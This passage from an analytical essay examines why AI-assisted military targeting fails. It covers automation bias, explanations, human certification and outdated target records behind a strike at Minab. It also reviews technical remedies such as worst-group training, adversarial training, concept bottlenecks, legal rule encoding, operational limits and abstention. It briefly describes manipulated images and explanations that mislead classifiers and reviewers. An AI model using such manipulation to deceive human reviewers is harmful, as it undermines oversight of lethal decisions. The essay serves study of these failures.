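rounds with AI advice in total. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include almost all of them, whether or not the AI disagreed. Many of the supposed rejections would then be cadets who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

Algorithm aversion can be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

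Reviewers may be least careful when an aid is nearly always right. The cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the aid had undergone extensive testing. This is sensible if the description is accurate, but it makes them more likely to accept the aid's remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more errors from automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A targeting officer who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row may similarly fail to notice that the next one is wrong.

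### Do explanations help?

Some systems highlight the parts of an image that led to a label, which could help a reviewer notice a wrong cue. Highlighting revealed that the husky classifier relied on snow, but that classifier had one obvious fault that recurred across ten pictures. Someone who reviews a single target has less evidence. Even Lapuschkin and colleagues, who were looking for such faults, missed one when they examined images individually.

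Explanations can also raise trust without helping people detect errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that make people question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A classifier's explanation can be wrong even when its label is right. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The classifier still labelled it "truck", but the explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky. A reviewer who trusted that explanation might reject a correct label. Amoroso and colleagues consider such manipulation a serious obstacle to human control because they think operators need to know why a system recommends an action.

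Even a faithful explanation covers only the step from the image to the label. If it highlights the wheels and the cargo bed, the reviewer can see that relevant features support the label "truck", but can't learn from it who owns the truck.

### Errors that match the picture

Reviewers are best at catching errors that conflict with something they can see:

| Error | What the reviewer sees | Can the picture expose it? | What else would help |
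|---|---|---|---|
| An altered photograph of a bus gets the label "ostrich" | A bus | Yes, at a glance | Nothing more needed |
| An intact building gets the label "damaged" because its neighbours are in ruins | An intact building | Usually, if the image is sharp | An earlier image |
| A record lists a school as barracks, and it looks the same from above | A building that fits the record | No | Recent information from the ground |
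| A system marks a rescue worker as a militant because the training labels did | A person | No | The definition behind the label |
| A civilian truck gets the label "truck", and staff assume it carries weapons | A truck | No, because the label is right | Its cargo, owner and destination |

The fail-safe argument is therefore strongest for errors caused by wrong cues, at least when the reviewer has a clear image, and weaker for wrong labels. A recent image could have exposed the error at Minab, but many records go out of date without any visible sign. When the label is right but the inference from it is wrong, a closer look at the image may even make a reviewer more confident, because the image confirms the label.

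If an army tests its reviewers mostly on absurd labels, they will score very well, but the army will learn little about how many outdated records they would catch.

### The case for certification

The fail-safe argument also assumes that people identify targets well. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, disputes this in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). In 1994 two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller in contact with the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

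Cummings's other example is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Faulty maps had led to the wrong coordinates, and the review process failed to catch the mistake.

In 2019, Cummings wanted people to keep identifying moving targets. Pilots facing such targets have little time and are prone to bias, but she considered computer vision even less reliable. For fixed, well-mapped targets, she argued that guided missiles already did better than pilots. She considers a pilot who watches a camera feed until impact, under stress and with seconds to react, a poor safeguard. She thinks human control is most meaningful earlier, when people decide which targets to attack and under what conditions. An article in Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about commanders who set a mission's area, target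 types and abort procedures in advance.

Cummings therefore proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". People would certify that the target is legitimate, and tests would have to show that the weapon identifies targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that passed.

If trained people misidentify 2% of vehicles in certain conditions, a tester would need 149 independent trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a weapon does better, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05. That is feasible for one kind of terrain in one season. But Cummings acknowledges that engineers can't predict which unfamiliar conditions will cause errors, and the trials would give little assurance about those. Vision models have improved greatly since 2019, but accuracy dropped sharply when Shaya tested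 radar recognition in new scenes, which suggests that this difficulty remains.

Cummings's fixed-target cases also involve errors that a certificate for the weapon would not cover. At Minab, as in Belgrade, people had approved the wrong building, and a more accurate missile would have been more likely to hit it. Cummings would place both errors in the human part of the process, which she also wants to certify.

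Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to comparing humans with machines because most militaries combine them, which makes their errors increasingly hard to separate. People label the training data, software proposes targets, and officers approve them. If Bo is right, it is not enough to test the software alone or people without it. The published comparison of Project Maven with human analysts has this limitation, because it doesn't show how well analysts did with the software.

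## What narrows the gap, and by how much?

The evidence is strongest for remedies that address a classifier's reliance on wrong cues, because researchers can make test images that separate the cue from the category and count the errors. Few studies have measured how much keeping better records reduces wrong labels in practice, or how much limiting a system's use reduces wrong inferences.

### Broader training data

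If the training images show cows on beaches and in car parks as well as on grass, a model gains less by using grass as a cue. Such variety is probably the main reason CLIP scored about 40 percentage points higher than an older network on ObjectNet. In 2022 Fang and colleagues trained comparable models with and without captions. They found that the variety of the training images explained most of CLIP's robustness and that the captions explained very little.

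Data from a new source can also introduce a new shortcut. A model can learn to use the hospital as a cue only when its training X-rays come from more than one hospital. Compton and colleagues tested this in *When More is Less* (2023) with four public X-ray collections. In 43% of the combinations, adding a second hospital's images lowered accuracy for the patient group the model handled worst. Quantity alone also did little for radar images. Shaya's 2026 model was pretrained on about 180,000 of them and still failed in cluttered new scenes.

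### Birds on the wrong background

When developers know which cue is misleading, they can change the training itself. The standard test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. The training set has 4,795 images:

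| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that used only the background would classify 4,555 of these images (95%) correctly and misclassify every bird whose background doesn't match its type. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, and the 56 waterbirds on land make up about 1% of them.

Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

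minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The program gives each group a weight. After every training step, it raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss, so their images count more in the next step. Once the model improves on waterbirds on land, another group may have the highest loss, and the weight shifts to that group.

This helped less than one might expect, because a large network can memorise all the training images, including the 56 rare ones. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so weighting the groups differently has little effect. The team got better results with strong regularisation, which penalises large network weights and makes memorising harder. A further adjustment required a lower training loss on small groups, because performance on those tends to drop more on new images.

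| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, strong regularisation | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, strong regularisation, small-group adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found a cheaper method, which they described in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022):

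1. Train the network on the biased images in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, so that the representation no longer changes.
3. Collect a few hundred images with equal numbers from each group.
4. Fit new weights for the last layer on these images alone.

In the balanced images, the background does not predict the bird, so with the new weights the network's output depends little on it. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. (The 74.9% is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% because the two teams set up ordinary training differently.) The network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

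The loss in average accuracy is hard to avoid because that average uses the training proportions, in which the background helps to predict the bird.

Both methods require someone to identify the misleading cue and sort images by it. In 2021, Liu and colleagues reduced this work by training a model briefly, then training a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. The second model's accuracy was 86.7% on the group where it did worst, although the researchers still needed some sorted images to choose its settings.

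Waterbirds is now a fairly easy test. In 2022 Izmailov and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on its worst group by retraining the last layer of stronger networks. For classifying land and building use from satellite images, the best accuracy on the hardest region of the world was only 50%.

### Places nobody photographed

Retraining with balanced groups helps only with a cue that someone has found. Methods for domain generalisation have the more ambitious aim of training a model on several sources so that it works on a new one. One of them, CORAL, trains the model to produce representations with similar averages and correlations for every source, in the hope that whatever differs between sources is irrelevant.

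In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 13 such methods with ordinary training in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They gave each method the same kind of network and as much tuning, and tested it on data from a source left out of training. None beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. On camera-trap pictures from a new location, ordinary training was right 46.1% of the time and CORAL 47.6%.

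Earlier papers reported larger gains partly because they compared new methods with poorly tuned ordinary training. Tuning is also difficult in practice because developers choosing settings can't use images from the place where the system will work, or that place would no longer be unfamiliar.

Scores have risen considerably since 2020, mostly thanks to models pretrained on web images. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) divided the test images by how well the pretrained model already matched them to the right words. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method struggled on the rest. This is discouraging for military use, because the web contains few captioned infrared or radar images of vehicles.

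### Training on altered pictures

Adversarial training deals with cues so faint that nobody could sort images by them. At each step, the program searches for the small change d that most increases the model's loss on an image, then adjusts the model to give the altered image its original label:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over d of loss(x + d, y) ], with size(d) ≤ ε

Any cue that the search can reverse becomes useless, so the model has to rely on the others. The method is slow because each training step includes a multi-step search.

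The robust ImageNet models on the RobustBench leaderboard are much more accurate than ordinary models on adversarially altered images, but on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered ones.

Tsipras and colleagues showed in 2018 why some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In their artificial example, one strong feature is right 95% of the time, and many weak ones are each only slightly better than chance but together are almost always right. An attacker can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. They proved that if a model's error rate on unaltered data is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

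(0.95 / 0.05) × δ = 19δ

A model that is 99% accurate on unaltered data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, whereas a model that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate in both cases. Real photographs may not have this structure, though the trade-off on the leaderboard looks similar.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kind of change used in training. Replacing the background changes an image far more than ε allows. Moayeri and colleagues reported in 2022 that some adversarially trained networks relied on the background more than ordinary ones did, perhaps because the small changes used in training can't erase a whole background. A developer worried about both decoys and unfamiliar terrain would have to test for each separately.

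### Looking for the cue

Developers can audit a model to find cues they don't know about. The program that exposed the plain blue borders in Lapuschkin and colleagues' aeroplane pictures maps how much each pixel in a picture contributed to the label, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar ones. A person then looks at a few pictures from each group. For the older horse classifier, the program produced separate groups for the horse and rider, the copyright tag, and the wooden hurdles of a riding course.

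Grouping the maps lets a person review a handful of groups instead of thousands of maps. It can also supply the groups that the Waterbirds methods need, since a developer can rebalance pictures that share a suspicious cue. Neuhaus and colleagues used a related method on ImageNet in 2023 and collected 100 misleading cues, such as bird feeders for the hummingbird class.

But a person still has to recognise that a group is suspicious. In a 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that common explanation methods did poorly at revealing a cue the user did not already suspect, especially one hard to see, such as a slight blur. An audit also does not show what to do about a cue that is partly useful. When Guo and colleagues hid most of a building's surroundings from a damage detector, it stopped basing its label on the neighbours' condition but missed many of the destroyed buildings that stood among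 intact ones.

### Better labels

All these methods treat the labels as correct. If annotators mistook pipes for gun barrels, worst-group training would only make the model repeat that mistake more evenly across groups.

The gain from re-labelling depends on what was wrong with the labels. ImageNet's labels were mostly right to begin with. When Yun and colleagues used a strong model in 2021 to give each training picture several labels, tied to regions of the picture, a standard network's accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.9%. The health-care program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used a label that measured the wrong thing for every patient, and replacing it reduced the program's bias by 84%.

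Several annotators can remove accidental mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

of the time. If they all follow the same faulty instruction, three are no better than one. It can also help to keep their disagreement instead of taking a vote. In 2019 Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs and trained models on the proportions. These models did better on unfamiliar images than models trained on single labels, presumably because the proportions showed which pictures were ambiguous.

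### Records with dates

Correct labels can become outdated, so they need a date and someone to recheck them. If 2% of buildings changed use each year, about 13% of the entries in a database would be wrong after seven years (1 − 0.98⁷), and about 33% after 20 years. The Decoder reports that the imagery behind the Minab strike was seven years old, and that some US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

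A correction also has to reach the people who use the record, and the analyst's 2019 note about Minab never did. At least two US intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some targeting experts now propose automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person.

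Before Minab, software checks of this kind apparently ran only when a person suspected a problem. According to military experts who spoke to Albergotti, reviewers look over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images of the site. Nobody outside the military knows whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer who saw nothing odd would have had no reason to ask, so the software would not have been used to check for anomalies that reviewers missed.

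The military has since built checks of old intelligence into the Maven Smart System. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

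This addresses the failure at Minab quite directly, and the extra work could be modest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are based on outdated records, and a check flags nine of them along with 5% of the other 990. Reviewers would recheck about 59 sites. At half an hour each, that would take about 30 hours and remove nine wrong targets.

The error rates are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the upgraded system flags outdated records well. The military could measure this by inserting records it knows are outdated and counting how many the system flags. Even with the upgrade, Maven can't correct the official databases, so another program that uses them would still get the old entry.

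Flags also work only if people act on them. Senior commanders bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. A stricter system would hold back any target with an old record until someone confirmed it. Maven seems not to do this, since officials stress that it does not remove targets itself.

Staffing may matter as much as software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for it.

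### Concepts before conclusions

One approach to the third failure, in which the label is right but the conclusion is wrong, is to make the model show its intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of properties that people can understand, then computes its label from that list alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a network that predicted 112 properties of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used them to choose among 200 species.

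The concept model named the species correctly 80.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. When the researchers changed the backgrounds to no longer match the species, the concept model scored 51.8% and the ordinary network 37.3%. Many species share a wing colour, so no single background goes with it, and the concept model has less reason to use the background as a cue. Human-aligned representations, which developers adjust to match people's judgements of similarity, may also help with unfamiliar images, but they do not give the user a list of concepts to inspect.

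A targeting system built this way might display "mounted gun: yes; markings: none; moving towards troops: no" instead of "hostile vehicle". An analyst could correct a wrong entry and see how the result changes. They could also see that the list omits who owns the truck, an omission the single label would have hidden.

The list can be misleading, however. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry information about other things. The network might give "mounted gun" a score of 0.97 on a desert track and 0.93 elsewhere, and the final step could learn to use the difference. Rounding every score to yes or no removes most of this hidden information but can lower accuracy. Experiments with birds also can't show whether targeting staff would draw better conclusions from such a list.

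### Legal rules in the software

Other researchers want to combine learned recognition with explicit rules. Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, describe the general form, which in simplified notation is

y = g(f(x), z)

Here f(x) is what the network computes from the data, z is an outside rule or fact, and g combines them. If f(x) is "large building, vehicles outside" and z is "this address is a registered hospital", g could rule out an attack no matter how confident the network is.

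Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, work this out for the law of war. Their hypothetical system follows the steps by which commanders plan an attack and applies legal tests along the way. Let MA be the military advantage expected from an attack and IH the incidental harm to civilians. An attack passes the proportionality test if

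IH / MA ≤ p

where p is the highest acceptable ratio. Among the possible ways to attack, the system then chooses the one with the lowest IH / MA. It repeats its checks until the moment when nobody can recall the weapon.

A lawyer can read explicit rules and find faults in them. Suppose a rule picks the option with the lowest ratio of civilians harmed to military advantage. An option that would harm two civilians for an advantage of 10 has a ratio of 0.2, and one that would harm one civilian for an advantage of 4 has a ratio of 0.25, so the rule picks the option that harms more people. Whether that is lawful depends on how much advantage a commander must give up to spare a civilian, which the formula does not specify. In a neural network, the same choice would be spread over millions of weights, and nobody could read it.

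But the rules depend on accurate inputs. If a database lists a school as barracks, the estimate of IH may be close to zero, and the attack would then pass. Kwik and colleagues would let the system skip the tests for civilian harm in a purely military environment, so a wrong record could cause it to skip them when civilians are present. They don't claim that the necessary parts can be built, and the part that quantifies military advantage may be the hardest.

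### Fewer places and less time

Armies can also limit where, when and against what they use a system, as the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons. These limits reduce harmful errors without retraining the system. When 980 of 1,000 vehicles were civilian, the detector that found 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flagged 5% of civilian ones was right in only 27% of its alarms. In a closed area with the same 20 military vehicles but only 10 civilian ones, it would raise an average of 18 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones, so 97% of its alarms would be right.

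A time limit works similarly. If six civilian vehicles an hour pass through an area, a weapon with this detector has about a 1% chance of flagging at least one of them in two minutes and a 26% chance in an hour.

Kwik and colleagues point out that such limits can decide whether a weapon is lawful. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at Israeli cities, but a similar weapon might pass a legal review if its designers meant it only for places without civilians. An AI weapon that is poor at telling civilian from military objects might also be acceptable underwater.

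The limits depend on knowing where civilians are, and keeping that knowledge current takes staff. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping the presence of civilians in real time before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told ProPublica that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. This is a judgement by people close to the programme, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team has shrunk to one person and that the command is using AI instead. Software can help map where civilians are, but its errors would then affect both the choice of target and the check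 on that choice.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, giving no label when its confidence is below a threshold t. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI described a scoring rule that favors abstaining in these cases. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9. Ordinary accuracy tests give 0 for both a mistake and an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score.

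Abstention works well on familiar data. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv chose a threshold for ImageNet that kept errors to 2%, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five. At that threshold, the model declined to classify about 40% of the pictures.

The method depends on the model having low confidence when it is wrong. In the tank calculation, the best model has a confidence score of 0.98 when sky and shape agree and 0.61 when they conflict. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers 78% of the training images and is wrong on 2% of those. Once the weather is unrelated to tanks, it answers half of the images and is wrong on 15% of those, although its score on them is still 0.98. That is much better than the 50% error rate it would have without abstaining, but more than seven times the rate its users would expect.

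A model that used only the sky would give every picture a score of 0.90, so a threshold could only accept them all or reject them all, even after accuracy had dropped to 50%. The US Air Force's missile detector was a real example, with 90% confidence and about 25% accuracy. Abstention also doesn't help when the label is right but the inference drawn from it is wrong, since a model that labels a truck "truck" should have high confidence.

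In a 2020 study that included Waterbirds, Jones and colleagues found that letting models abstain can widen the accuracy gap between groups. Average accuracy rose as the models abstained more often, but accuracy on the worst-off group improved less and sometimes fell, because the models made many of their mistakes on that group with high confidence. After worst-group training had made accuracy similar across groups, abstention helped all of them. Developers may therefore have to reduce a model's reliance on the wrong cue before they use abstention.

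Chat models can decline to answer a question and explain why, but in 2025 they did not do so reliably. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions with no definite answer, including some that depended on outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.
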